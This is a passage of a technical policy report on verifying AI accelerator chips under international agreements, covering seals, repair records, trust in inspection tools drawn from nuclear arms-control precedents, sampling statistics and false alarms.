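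*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists enclosures for accelerators, then still only a proposal, among ways to verify how owners use their chips. At least one company, TamperSec, is developing them. A recruitment post by jonathan h says the company's product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications of AI chips, but gives no test results. There seems to be no public test of an enclosure around a top accelerator running at full load.

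The most drastic response to tampering is to destroy the chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a BSides Las Vegas talk, reports eight trials of small explosive charges on the Nvidia P100, an accelerator from 2016. Four destroyed the chip. In the others, the chip came off the board, survived, or was left in an unclear state. The trials did not include a sensor to trigger the charge, and the speaker acknowledges that a product would need permits and a certified container.

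Inspectors probably shouldn't want an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in 100 years, a site with 16,384 of them would have about 164 false alarms a year, or three a week. Someone would have to check each alarm if the enclosures only recorded it, but if they destroyed the chips, at $30,000 each, the owner would lose nearly $5 million of hardware a year. Destruction makes sense for protecting secrets that a thief could copy in a minute, but under an agreement with regular inspections, the response to tampering can usually wait until the next visit.

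### How many seals a year of repairs would break

Hardware in large clusters fails often, so repairs will be the most common reason for broken seals. Meta's figures from training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024 are still among the most detailed published by any company. Faulty accelerators caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faults in their memory caused another 72. Other parts of the 2,048 servers, such as network cards, drives and power supplies, caused about 21. Most of the rest came from software, network equipment and unplanned maintenance.

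At that rate, accelerators and their memory would fail about 1,490 times a year, or once for every 11 accelerators. Restarting the chip clears some of these faults, and Meta didn't say how many modules its technicians replaced. The table gives one case in which a third of the accelerator faults need a new module and another in which they all do. Both cases assume that technicians also open a server for each of the roughly 142 faults a year in other server parts, and that faults strike servers at random. Each of Meta's racks held two servers.

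| Where the seal is | Seals at the site | Intact after a year, if a third of accelerator faults need a new module | Intact after a year, if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each module | 16,384 | 97% | 91% |
| Each server | 2,048 | 73% | 45% |
| Each rack | 1,024 | 54% | 20% |

Seals on racks would be the least durable, since technicians would break 46% to 80% of them within a year. Technicians would break 640 to 1,630 server seals a year (some servers' more than once), and an owner could easily hide an illegal opening among the legitimate ones. Seals on modules last much longer, but the inspector has to open the server to see them. A sensible compromise may be to seal both servers and modules, and check the module seals only in servers whose outer seal is new.

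These are rough estimates. In 2024, Meta also published failure rates for two research clusters of older A100s, which work out to about 0.9 and 2.4 failures per server a year. Those counts include problems that needed no repair, but the gap between them shows how much two sites of one company can differ. Nvidia's newer racks use liquid cooling and hold 72 accelerators, so their rates may differ too. If their rates are similar, each enclosure should be small, because owners will not long accept breaking open an enclosure of 72 accelerators to repair one. Designers could also install a few spare accelerators and leave the broken ones in place.

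Inspectors' workload grows with the size of the site. A data center with 100,000 H100s would have between about 3,900 and 9,900 server seals broken each year. At the higher rate, three such sites would have more seals broken in a year than the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021.

### A repair record that keeps seals useful

No inspector can attend 10 to 27 repairs a day, so the owner's technicians would have to replace the seals. The IAEA may face a similar problem in Sweden, where operators will ship spent fuel to an underground store about once a day for decades. Sending an inspector to attach and remove every seal would be onerous, according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017). The paper examines seals that the operator could apply, check and remove with the agency's approval.

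At a data center, the two sides could agree on a numbered stock of seals and a record of each repair. The record would need at least:

- the time, the server, and the numbers of the old and new seals
- the fault, with the server's own error log from before the repair
- the serial numbers and attested identities of the modules that came out and went in
- photographs of the open server before and after
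- where the removed module is now.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that US rules already require some approved foreign data centers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and proposes that the government extend these duties to others. Cameras over the repair benches would also help. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras, modeled on the IAEA's, that inspectors check on site.

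The last item on the list is the most important under an agreement that counts chips. At Meta's rate, an owner could remove roughly 500 to 1,500 accelerators a year from this site as broken. If some still worked, the owner could assemble them elsewhere while every seal and repair record in the declared hall remained in order. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends that owners discard failed devices verifiably. Owners could keep removed modules in a sealed room until the next inspection, and either destroy them in front of the inspector or show the maker's receipt for their return.

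An inspector can also check the number of recorded repairs. If a site normally replaces about 500 modules a year, chance would rarely take the total above 550. An owner who altered 1% of the accelerators and recorded each as a repair would add 164 to the total, which should be obvious. But if the owner had recorded false repairs since the first year, the total would look normal, so the inspector would also want to compare it with totals at similar sites and with the maker's warranty records.

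She should then choose some of the repaired servers at random and compare their modules with the baseline photographs. If one repair in ten had hidden an alteration, checking 29 servers would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided she could recognise it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on monitoring with existing hardware, describes a design that depends on guards, access controls and inspections, and doesn't rely on seals, fingerprints or signing keys as the only defence against tampering.

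## Trusting a testing tool that one side supplies

Many checks on an accelerator need a device, if only to read a seal. The most convenient would be a handheld reader that shows "genuine" or "not genuine" a few seconds after the inspector holds it against a module. If the inspected side builds this reader, the inspector will worry that it passes certain fakes. If the inspector's side builds it, the data center's owner will worry that it copies secrets, such as the AI models on the servers, or plants code that keeps running after the inspector leaves.

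The radiation detectors used in nuclear inspections raise the same two fears. Arms-control specialists use "tool authentication" to mean the inspector's assurance that a tool's readings are true, and "tool certification" to mean the inspected side's assurance that the tool is safe and leaks no secrets.

### Whoever handles the tool last

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) write in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that satisfying either side alone is fairly easy. Satisfying both is harder because each side typically wants to be the last to examine the tool in private. If the inspector's engineers take the tool apart and approve it, the inspected side will want to check that they added nothing. But once the tool has spent a night in the inspected side's laboratory, the inspector can't be sure that it is still the one her engineers approved.

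If an inspector brings her own reader, she has little trouble authenticating it, but the accelerators' owner has to certify a device that a rival's intelligence service may have prepared. If the owner supplies the reader, certification is easy but authentication is hard, especially because the owner also controls the building. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor who works on nuclear verification, says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a party in that position "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

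The two sides also need different degrees of assurance. MacArthur and colleagues write that in a nuclear inspection, the inspected side wants total confidence in certification, while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence in authentication. This is reasonable, since nobody can take back a leaked secret, but an inspector who misses a fake on one visit may catch it on the next. MacArthur and colleagues think balance is restored because either side can veto a tool, and because the host of one inspection will be the inspector at another and so has a reason not to abuse its position. The second reason would apply to an agreement between the United States and China, but less well to one with many members, most of which would have few accelerators to inspect.

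An international inspectorate could supply the tools instead. The IAEA usually designs and builds its own equipment, then gives the host a chance to certify it. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recommends a new inspectorate for any multilateral AI treaty. But that inspectorate might struggle to hire people who could take a reader apart and understand it. The paper gives inspectors' pay at existing agencies as $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and senior engineers' pay at leading AI companies as $500,000 to $3 million.

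### Neutron counters under the INF Treaty and New START

The most successful precedent is a neutron counter. Sandia National Laboratories designed it in the late 1980s for the INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range land-based missiles. According to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*, inspectors used it to tell banned missiles from permitted longer-range ones. Inspectors reused the equipment under START and New START, the later treaties on long-range weapons, to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

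New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out how the two sides came to trust a counter that the inspecting side supplied.

1. The inspecting side hands over one sample of each model, and the inspected side has 30 days to examine it and accept or refuse it.
2. The inspecting side brings one to three sets to the airport where its inspectors will arrive. The inspected side has eight hours to examine them and may partly take them apart, as long as it damages nothing.
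3. The sets stay there in tamper-proof containers, in a secure room that neither side may enter without the other.
4. When inspectors arrive, they look for signs of tampering, choose a set and test it with a small neutron source. The counter's sensitivity has to be within 15% of its laboratory value.

The first two steps certify the tool, and the last two keep it authentic while it is on the other side's territory. If somebody had tampered with every container, the inspectors could use an additional set they had brought. If both sides agreed, the inspected side could also supply the counters, under nearly the same rules in reverse. It then had to provide documents explaining how the counters worked, and the inspectors could take them partly apart, seal them and choose which to use.

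The same annex covers the satellite receiver that confirmed the position of a missile silo, which the inspected side always supplied. Inspectors tested two receivers at two places whose coordinates both sides had already agreed, one chosen by the escort and one by an inspector. They then sealed the receivers in a case until they reached the silo. The test would catch a broken receiver, but it could not show that the receiver would still report the correct position at the silo, where the host might have had a reason to make it give a false one.

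This arrangement seems to have worked, and the original counters served for about 30 years. By the end, Sandia's staff were calling retired suppliers for spare parts. The replacement went through about 1,000 tests, including rolling a detector in its case down a steep hill. Russia then examined it for 30 days before approving it. Sandia built fewer than 24 sets.

The neutron counters had two advantages that a chip reader would lack. Counting neutrons is simple, so 30 days were enough to understand the equipment, and the result was not secret, because the object was supposed to contain nothing nuclear. A reader for accelerators would also go out of date much sooner, because a new generation of Nvidia chips has come out about every two years.

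### A light that shows only pass or fail

Arms control became much harder when inspectors wanted to measure actual warheads, because a warhead's radiation can reveal its design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a system that takes the full measurement but shows the inspector only whether the object passed. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* (2002) describes the basic layout, in which the detectors and the computer that analyses their data sit inside the barrier and only unclassified results can reach the display outside.

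A barrier like this protects the host's secrets by hiding the evidence the inspector would use to check the result. Glaser tells a story, posted on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, about Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s. The Americans wouldn't let them examine classified weapon components directly and instead showed them a green light on a radiation detector. One of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

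The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to do better in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Their system would check whether an object contained plutonium, how much it contained, and in what mixture of isotopes (varieties of plutonium with different weights). VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* describes this method as one of the initiative's most important results. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory later built the machine, called AVNG, and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009.

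*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains how AVNG's designers tried to win the observers' trust. AVNG had two modes. With a classified object inside, it showed only red and green lights. With an unclassified one, it also showed the full measurements, so the observers could check the lights against them. That check is useful only if the machine otherwise works the same way in both modes, so the designers gave it two computers. One controlled the display and had the information about which kind of object was inside. The other did the measuring and could not receive any information from the first.

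The Americans were not allowed into the room with the machine. They sat in a conference room with a telephone, and each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's work. To check that the video was not an old recording, they phoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they also handed over something unpredictable, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in that day's video. They chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next, and once had them measure an empty container instead of one holding radioactive sources.

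All of this is good evidence that the video was recent and that the machine responded correctly to a few known samples, but weaker evidence that it would give a true result for a warhead. Thron and colleagues acknowledge that authenticating such a system generally involves many layers that each add some confidence, without making it absolute.

### Designing the tool together

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier in 2007, the first joint attempt at this kind of research by a state with nuclear weapons and one without. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, they started with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that is no use in a bomb's core, so that both teams could talk freely. In 2012 they tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay, in Scotland, where it checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold.

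Joint design greatly reduces the number of places where one side can hide something, because each side knows what every part is for. MacArthur and colleagues would forbid "black boxes", parts that the other side does not fully understand, and would require documents complete enough for an outsider to build a copy. Both sides would keep identical reference copies of the finished tool. But one side could still notice a flaw in the shared design and say nothing, and whoever manufactures the parts could tamper with them. Russia built AVNG, for example, even though it grew out of years of joint meetings.

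Britain and Norway also wrote the device's software in two languages to find out which version was easier to authenticate. One version is in Ada, a programming language that people can read fairly easily, and a program called a compiler turns it into the instructions that the processor runs. The other is in assembly code, which is tedious to read but corresponds almost line by line to those instructions. An inspector who checks the Ada version has to trust the compiler. She can avoid most of that trust by checking the assembly version instead, but she then has much more to read.

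After eight years, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) still described the device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. A 2010 exercise had shown one reason. Norwegians played the inspectors at a British site, and the hosts told them so little about the building that they could not judge whether somebody might fool the detector from outside. Even a testing tool that nobody has tampered with can report on the wrong thing if the inspected side controls what it is connected to.

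### A detector built on an Apple IIe

The devices above contain ordinary processors, and nobody can search a modern processor for hidden functions in 30 days. Kütt and Glaser therefore built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors (*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, 2019). An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors.

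An old processor such as the 6502 is easier to trust in a testing tool because it is too simple to hide much, and its designers could not have planned to cheat in an inspection that nobody had thought of. The 6502 may also be the best understood processor in the world, because enthusiasts have photographed its die, worked out the complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. An inspector could download a golden reference, which is a trusted record of the design to compare the chip against.

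The prototype is an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, with two added circuit boards and a standard radiation detector. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the count in each group, Mᵢ, with the count from an object known to be genuine, Tᵢ:

χ² = (M₁ − T₁)²/T₁ + … + (M₁₂ − T₁₂)²/T₁₂

A large χ² means the two objects differ. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times alone, and then 150 times with a weak caesium source behind it. A threshold of 100 clearly separated the two sets of results. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, smaller than a typical formatted page of text like this.

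This demonstration shows that a trustworthy tool can be very simple, but it used small laboratory sources, not warheads. An inspector would also have to check the bought power supply module and the more modern converter chip on the added boards. Factories still make the 6502, so a chip that looks 40 years old could be new. Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming the age of the parts or comparing them with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope. They also publish their circuit diagrams. Open hardware lets anyone look for flaws in the design, but it doesn't show that a particular device matches the diagram.

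A computer as simple as an Apple IIe could do some of the checks on an accelerator. By a rough estimate, it might take half an hour to verify one digital signature of the kind on an Nvidia attestation report, while a laptop takes about a millisecond. That delay would be bearable for a few disputed chips. The Apple IIe could not check the large matrix products used to test speed, because a single matrix would fill about two gigabytes and the computer normally has 64 or 128 kilobytes of memory.

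Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that nearly 30 years of research had not produced a system acceptable to both sides. In their view, the host would have to let the system measure classified objects, and the inspector would need high confidence in the result, which might require examining the equipment afterwards.

### What trials can't rule out

The inspector could test the handheld reader on 150 modules she knows to be genuine and 150 she knows to be false, and count its mistakes. This is well worth doing because it would expose a badly made reader and would measure false accepts and false rejects, which the studies of several accelerator checks have not measured.

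If the reader makes no mistakes in 300 trials, an inspector can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, but only under conditions like those of the trials. A dishonest supplier could build in a hidden trigger, a condition known only to the supplier that changes how the reader behaves. The reader would then give correct results in every trial and wrong ones only during the actual inspection.

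Volkswagen did something similar with about 11 million diesel cars. Their software detected when a car was in an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly, but on the road some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed their official tests for years. Researchers began to expose the deception when they measured the exhaust during ordinary driving.

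Running more trials doesn't solve the problem, because there are too many possible triggers to test. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, testers who tried a billion numbers a second could need 585 years to find it. They would also have to know that the trigger was a number, and not a date or a sequence of events.

Designers can make triggers harder to use by limiting what the tool can sense. A tool without a clock, a radio or a keyboard has fewer ways to detect that a real inspection has begun. AVNG's designers applied this idea by keeping the machine's mode hidden from the measuring computer. But a tool must receive some information about the object to do its job. AVNG's computer still received the radiation, so in principle a rigged version could have distinguished a familiar test sample from a warhead.

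Inspectors can also make the trials harder to recognise by including known samples in a real inspection. MacArthur and colleagues found it difficult to see how this could be done with plutonium, since the host would have to own the sample and would know which one it was. It should be easier with accelerators. An inspector could bring a few modules, some genuine and some fake, and have a third party mix them with modules from the hall before anyone uses the reader. The owner might reasonably refuse to plug her modules into working servers, so the tests would need a separate machine.

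### One reader out of ten

With random selection, the inspector doesn't have to guess the trigger. The inspected side delivers several supposedly identical readers, and she randomly picks one to use and others to take apart in her own laboratory. MacArthur and colleagues propose this for tools that the inspector can't examine directly. The inspected side certifies every copy before she chooses, so it knows the one she uses is safe. Leftover copies stay under joint seal as spares.

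Suppose that there are N readers, that the supplier has rigged r of them, and that the inspector uses one and dismantles k others. The chance that she gets a rigged reading and doesn't find out is

P = (r/N) · C(N − r, k) / C(N − 1, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first part is the chance that she uses a rigged reader, and the second is the chance that the readers she dismantles are all honest. The table shows the results for ten readers when she dismantles four.

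| Readers rigged | Chance of an undetected rigged reading | Chance that dismantling exposes the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 40% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 67% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 83% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 93% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 98% |

The supplier has its best chance of success, about 11%, if it rigs two. A cautious supplier would rig only one, because the second adds about one percentage point to its chance of success and 27 points to its chance of exposure. Either way, it would take a large risk for a small chance of success, so a state that cared about the agreement or its reputation would probably not try.

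Dismantling more readers helps only up to a point. If the supplier rigs one of ten readers, the inspector has a 10% chance of ending up with it even if she dismantles all but the one she uses. Ordering more readers doesn't help much by itself. With 100 readers and four dismantled, the supplier's best chance of getting her to use a rigged one is still 8.4%. To bring that down to 1%, she would have to dismantle 50 of the 100. If a reader cost $1,000, those 50 would cost less than two H100s, but dismantling them would take her engineers a lot of time.

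The weakest assumption behind these figures is that dismantling a rigged reader always reveals the fault. If the inspector finds the fault in only half the rigged readers she dismantles, the supplier's best plan is to rig four readers, and its chance of success rises to 18%. If she finds it in only one in ten, the supplier should rig all ten, and will succeed 66% of the time. Both figures assume that finding the fault in one reader doesn't change her chance of finding it in another. If the fault is in a chip that nobody can examine well enough, she won't find it however many readers she dismantles. Random selection therefore works best with simple tools, such as one based on the 6502.

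Random selection also fails if somebody can alter or swap the reader after the inspector has chosen it. She has to keep it in sight or under seal until she uses it, and do the same with the readers she takes home. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this can become cumbersome and expensive, and that the practicalities of random selection are not well understood.

The inspector could also dismantle the reader she used, which would close most of the remaining gap. She would then discover a rigged reading a few weeks late, which is soon enough for many purposes. The inspected side would object that this reader has been connected to its hardware and may have recorded something. One answer is to build readers that keep no data when the power is off, which is already a design rule for nuclear information barriers. The program also has to be in a form that can't erase its own traces. Kütt and Glaser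 were exploring punched cards, which would let both sides see the program and leave the reader with nothing to rewrite.

When the inspector supplies the readers, the inspected side can use random selection too. It randomly picks the reader she will use and dismantles some of the others to look for anything that copies data. But even a 1% chance of losing a valuable AI model may be too high, so the inspected side will want further protection. The simplest is to keep the reader in the building permanently, or destroy it after use, so that no copied data leaves. To guard against planted code, the inspected side can limit the reader to modules that have been removed from their servers, and reinstall the modules' firmware before putting them back.

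### When the tool is a server

For many accelerators, the closest equivalent to the handheld reader is a service that the manufacturer runs. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, checks attestation reports and returns a pass or a fail. An outside inspector who relied on it would be in much the same position as the Russian looking at the green light. The manufacturer also publishes the reference values and acts as the certificate authority, which vouches for each chip's key.

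Random selection doesn't work on a server because there is only one, outsiders can't take it apart, and its operator can change it between requests. The operator could have it answer 9,999 requests correctly and one falsely. Trials with known samples are also weak, because the operator can often tell who is asking and have the server answer those requests correctly.

Some remedies still exist, and they work better for data than for live answers.

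- Besides saving their own copies of reference values and certificates, both sides could use a public log. Web browsers already rely on such logs for website certificates. The operators can add entries but can't remove any without being noticed. A similar log for accelerators would expose a certificate that the maker had issued secretly for one site.
- Checking software can run on the inspector's own computer. If its source code is public, each side can compile it separately and confirm that the resulting programs are identical.
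- A live answer, such as whether the maker has revoked a key, should carry a signature and a date. A false answer would then leave lasting evidence. The inspector could also send the request through a neutral party, so that the operator doesn't know which site it concerns.

None of these measures helps if the manufacturer issued a valid certificate for a fake chip at the factory. A log would contain that certificate, and all copies of the log would match.

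Governments are already suspicious of the companies that would run these services. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain, with supporting documents, concerns that others could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors. A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). But by August 12, Chinese authorities had sent various companies notices discouraging them from using H20s, most strongly for government and national security work, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported.

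This is evidence of distrust, not of a back door. China also has a commercial reason to steer its companies towards Chinese chips. But the worry had some basis, because in May 2025 American lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act and said that the technology for its tracking requirements existed, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Chinese authorities were suspicious of the H20 even though Chinese companies could take one apart on their own premises, so they would be very unlikely to accept a pass from a server in California that they can't examine.

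### Which accelerator checks need a trusted reader

Accelerators have a large advantage over warheads because much of the raw evidence isn't secret. For example, both sides can take away a copy of an attestation report and check it on as many computers as they like, with software from different sources. No single tool has to be trustworthy, because a rigged one would give different results from the rest.

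| Check | Tool | How to confirm that the tool is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers, condition of visible seals | Eyes and a camera | Both sides keep the pictures |
| Size of the die | Callipers | Measure a metal block of known size |
| Speed | A clock, then any laptop | Check the answer again elsewhere |
| Attestation | Any laptop | Check the report again elsewhere |
| Power draw | Current sensor | Measure an electric heater of known power |
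| Layout of the die | Infrared camera | Photograph a known chip |
| Memory map, fingerprint | A program on the chip and its host computer | Difficult; repeat it on a machine that both sides built |
| Single module outside its server | Test machine with a special baseboard | Joint design and random selection |
| Joints and stacks inside the package | X-ray machine with imaging software | Known samples, supplied blind |
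| Individual logic cells | Electron microscope and analysis software | Give both sides the images, or run a blind test |

The first six need only simple tools. A camera or a current sensor could still contain a hidden trigger, but each side can bring its own and compare the results on the spot. If the owner objects to an inspector's camera in the hall, the two sides could use one that the owner buys from an ordinary shop chosen by the inspector. Attestation needs only simple tools, but the inspector still has to trust the maker's keys.

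The memory map and the fingerprint are harder to trust because the program runs inside the thing it is testing. The test machine for single modules is the most like the imaginary reader. It must touch the accelerator directly, it contains complicated parts, and both sides have good reasons to fear it. If the two sides can develop only one tool jointly, it should probably be this one.

Even then, the machine could just supply power, pass on the inspector's challenge and record the reply, while each side used its own computers to judge whether the chip is genuine. That would remove most of the software in which a supplier could hide a trigger. A pass-or-fail display is necessary only when the evidence is secret, for example when inspectors compare images of a die with a designer's confidential map of its cells. The two sides would then face the same problem as the builders of AVNG.

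## Combining the checks in one inspection

Suppose an agreement lets inspectors visit a hall where the owner has declared 10,000 H200s, in 1,250 servers of eight each. Examining every module thoroughly would take months and break many of them. So the inspectors run quick checks on every chip, slower ones on a random sample, and laboratory examinations on a handful.

Nuclear inspectors divide their work in a similar way. According to the trade journal NEI Magazine, they first look for missing items, then measure items to within 1–10% without damaging them. They also send a few samples to laboratories, which can measure to within 0.1–1%. In a data center, the nearest equivalents of these three steps would be checking for a dummy in a slot, a chip of the wrong model, and a chip with altered silicon.

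### An illustrative visit

No agreement has adopted the procedure below, and the times are rough estimates.

1. Before the visit, the owner hands over a list of serial numbers, device certificates and slots. The inspectors compare it with the maker's records and with the lists from other sites. The two sides also agree on the permitted firmware, the pass mark for each test, and what happens when a chip fails.
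2. On the first morning, nobody may move a module. The inspectors block the routes by which data leaves the building and send all 10,000 chips a fresh attestation challenge at once, which takes about an hour. Meanwhile six people count the servers and check the outer seals. At half a minute per server, they need less than two hours.
3. An inspector draws 60 servers at random, and tells the owner which is next only when a team is standing in front of it. A technician unplugs the data cables. All eight chips attest again, then run the speed and memory tests together. At half an hour per server, four teams need about seven and a half hours.
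4. On the second day, the inspector draws 20 modules from those servers and technicians take them out. The inspectors compare the boards with photographs from an earlier visit, photograph the dies in infrared and X-ray the packages.
5. Three of the 20 go to a laboratory under both sides' seals, and the owner receives payment for them. The results arrive weeks or months later.

The inspector chooses every unit, so the owner may worry that she is steering the sample towards a particular customer's servers. Choosing the units by rolling dice in front of both sides would address that worry.

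The small samples in the last two steps limit what they can show. Three modules would have an 88% chance of including an altered chip if the owner had altered half the chips, but only a 3% chance if it had altered one in a hundred. The laboratory is therefore mainly useful for detecting changes to a large share of the chips in the hall.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing the power the whole hall draws with the power the declared chips should draw. At their rated maximum, 10,000 H200s would use 7 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. A reading much higher than expected would suggest undeclared chips. A reading close to the expected one is weak evidence that the chips are real, since almost any equipment can use power.

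### How many chips to test

Let f be the fraction of chips that are false, and s the test's sensitivity, meaning the share of false chips that it catches. A chip drawn at random is both false and caught with probability sf, so one draw exposes nothing with probability 1 − sf. If the draws are independent, n of them all expose nothing with probability (1 − sf)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false chip is therefore

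P = 1 − (1 − sf)ⁿ

Setting P to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − sf), rounded up.

| False chips in the hall | Perfect test | 80% sensitivity | 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

The number of chips in the hall hardly affects how many the inspector must test, unless the sample is a large share of the total. Fifty-nine chips are enough for the 5% case whether the owner has 10,000 or 100,000. For the 0.1% case, a perfect test would need only about 2,600 chips in this hall, because the inspector never draws the same chip twice.

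How the owner arranges the false chips matters more, because the teams test whole servers and the owner can pack the false chips into a few of them. With a perfect test, testing 60 servers still gives a 95% chance of detection if 5% of the chips are false. If only 1% are false, the chance is 47% when the owner has packed them into 13 servers, but over 99% when it has put one in each of 100 servers. To reach 95% in the packed case, the teams would have to test about 260 servers, which would take four working days instead of one.

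The weakest part of the calculation is s, because the formula assumes that the test has an independent chance of catching each false chip. An owner would probably use the same kind of false chip throughout, and the test might catch all of them or none. If there is an 80% chance that the test can recognise that kind at all, a larger sample cannot raise the chance of detection above 80%. Adding a different kind of test would then help more than testing more chips.

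Nuclear inspectors can put realistic numbers into such calculations. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, by researchers at the IAEA and three American institutions, describes a simulation that estimates an inspection's detection probability. Its inputs include the number of items, the number of measurements of each kind and the typical error of each measurement. A similar simulation for accelerators would need guessed error rates for most of the checks, because nobody has measured them.

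### Checks that can fail together

The table lists the false declarations an inspector might face in this hall or a similar one. (M) marks a check that depends on the chip's maker being honest, and (B) marks one that depends on a baseline, a record made when the chip was in a known condition.

| False declaration | Checks that can catch it | What they also depend on |
|---|---|---|
| A dummy in place of a diverted chip | Speed and memory tests; attestation (M); fingerprint (B) | No link to a chip elsewhere; for attestation, a key that nobody has extracted |
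| A weaker chip declared as an H200 | Speed and memory tests; attestation (M); registry (M) | No help from other chips during the tests |
| An H200 declared as an H20 | Attestation (M); registry (M) | Reference values that separate the two models; original serial numbers |
| Another H200 under a listed identity | Attestation (M); fingerprint (B); module seals (B) | An unextracted key; a fingerprint that survives restarts and ageing |
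| A safeguard switched off in firmware | Attestation (M) | Firmware measurements that cover the safeguard |
| A part added to the board | Photographs and X-rays (B); seals (B) | A baseline older than the alteration |
| A change inside the silicon | Electron microscope (M) | An honest design file, and a sample that includes an altered chip |
| Real chips left off the list | Registry totals (M); a search of unlisted boxes | Complete sales records; access to the whole site |

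If two tests each catch 80% of false chips and fail independently, together they catch 96%. If they fail for the same reason, they may still catch only 80%. Attestation and the registry can fail for the same reason, because a maker that lies about a chip can make its certificate and its sales record agree. Fingerprints, seals and photographs share a different weakness, because all three will match at every later visit if the chip was already false when the baseline was recorded.

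An American inspecting Huawei Ascends should ignore every check marked (M) unless she has another reason to trust Huawei. Three rows of the table then have no checks left: a strong chip declared as a weak one, a safeguard switched off in firmware, and a change inside the silicon. More inspectors or larger samples would not fill these gaps.

The speed and memory tests are valuable partly because they don't share these weaknesses. Monfared and colleagues distinguish four cases according to which parts of a machine an observer can trust. In the worst case, where both the host computer and the accelerator may be untrustworthy, ordinary attestation fails, but they argue that timing may still provide some information. Attestation and a timed calculation are the most useful pair of checks, since attestation identifies the unit and the calculation shows that a real accelerator of at least the measured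 speed is present.

### The cost of false alarms

Every test also rejects some genuine chips. If a test has a 1% false-reject rate, a sample of 59 genuine chips has a 45% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁹) of producing at least one alarm. A sample of 299, which is large enough to catch false chips when they make up 1% of the hall, has a 95% chance of raising an alarm even if every chip is genuine.

Retesting chips that fail can reduce false alarms. If errors are independent between runs and a chip is rejected only if it fails twice, the false-reject rate drops from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of a false alarm among 299 genuine chips is only 3%. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* also found that a second run removed the errors, but in a test of only 24 chips.

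Retesting also gives false chips a second chance to pass. A test with 80% sensitivity catches only 64% of them twice in a row, so the sample for the 5% case has to grow from 74 to 93. The larger sample is worthwhile because the chance of a false alarm in a hall with only genuine chips falls from 52% to about 1%. But retesting doesn't prevent false alarms caused by lasting faults, such as failing memory that always makes a genuine chip run slowly.

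The number of alarms is informative too. With a 1% false-reject rate and no retests, 299 genuine chips produce about three alarms on average, and eight or more about 1% of the time. The two sides could agree in advance that eight or more alarms would trigger a larger sample. Fewer than eight would not show that the hall is free of false chips, since 299 chips from a hall where 1% are false would produce only about six alarms on average, even if the test caught every false chip.

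### From an anomaly to an accusation

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out that a failed test could result from cheating, a random error in a chip, or a mistake in the checking software. Cheating becomes less risky if an owner can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. The paper cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning. It recommends that the parties run trials to learn which false alarms are typical, and agree on an investigation process that always ends by attributing the anomaly to a fault or to malice.

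For most anomalies in this hall, there is a common innocent cause to rule out.

| Anomaly | Common innocent cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A module is in the wrong slot | A technician moved it during a repair | Repair log and attested identity |
| The firmware doesn't match | The owner installed a new version early | Install an agreed version and attest again |
| The maker has revoked a certificate | An error, or pressure from a government | Compare the device key with the enrolment list |
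| The chip is too slow | Heat, a power limit or other work | Cool it, clear it and repeat the test |
| The fingerprint doesn't match | A new driver or a restart | Repeat with the driver used at enrolment |
| A seal is new | A repair | Repair record and baseline photographs |

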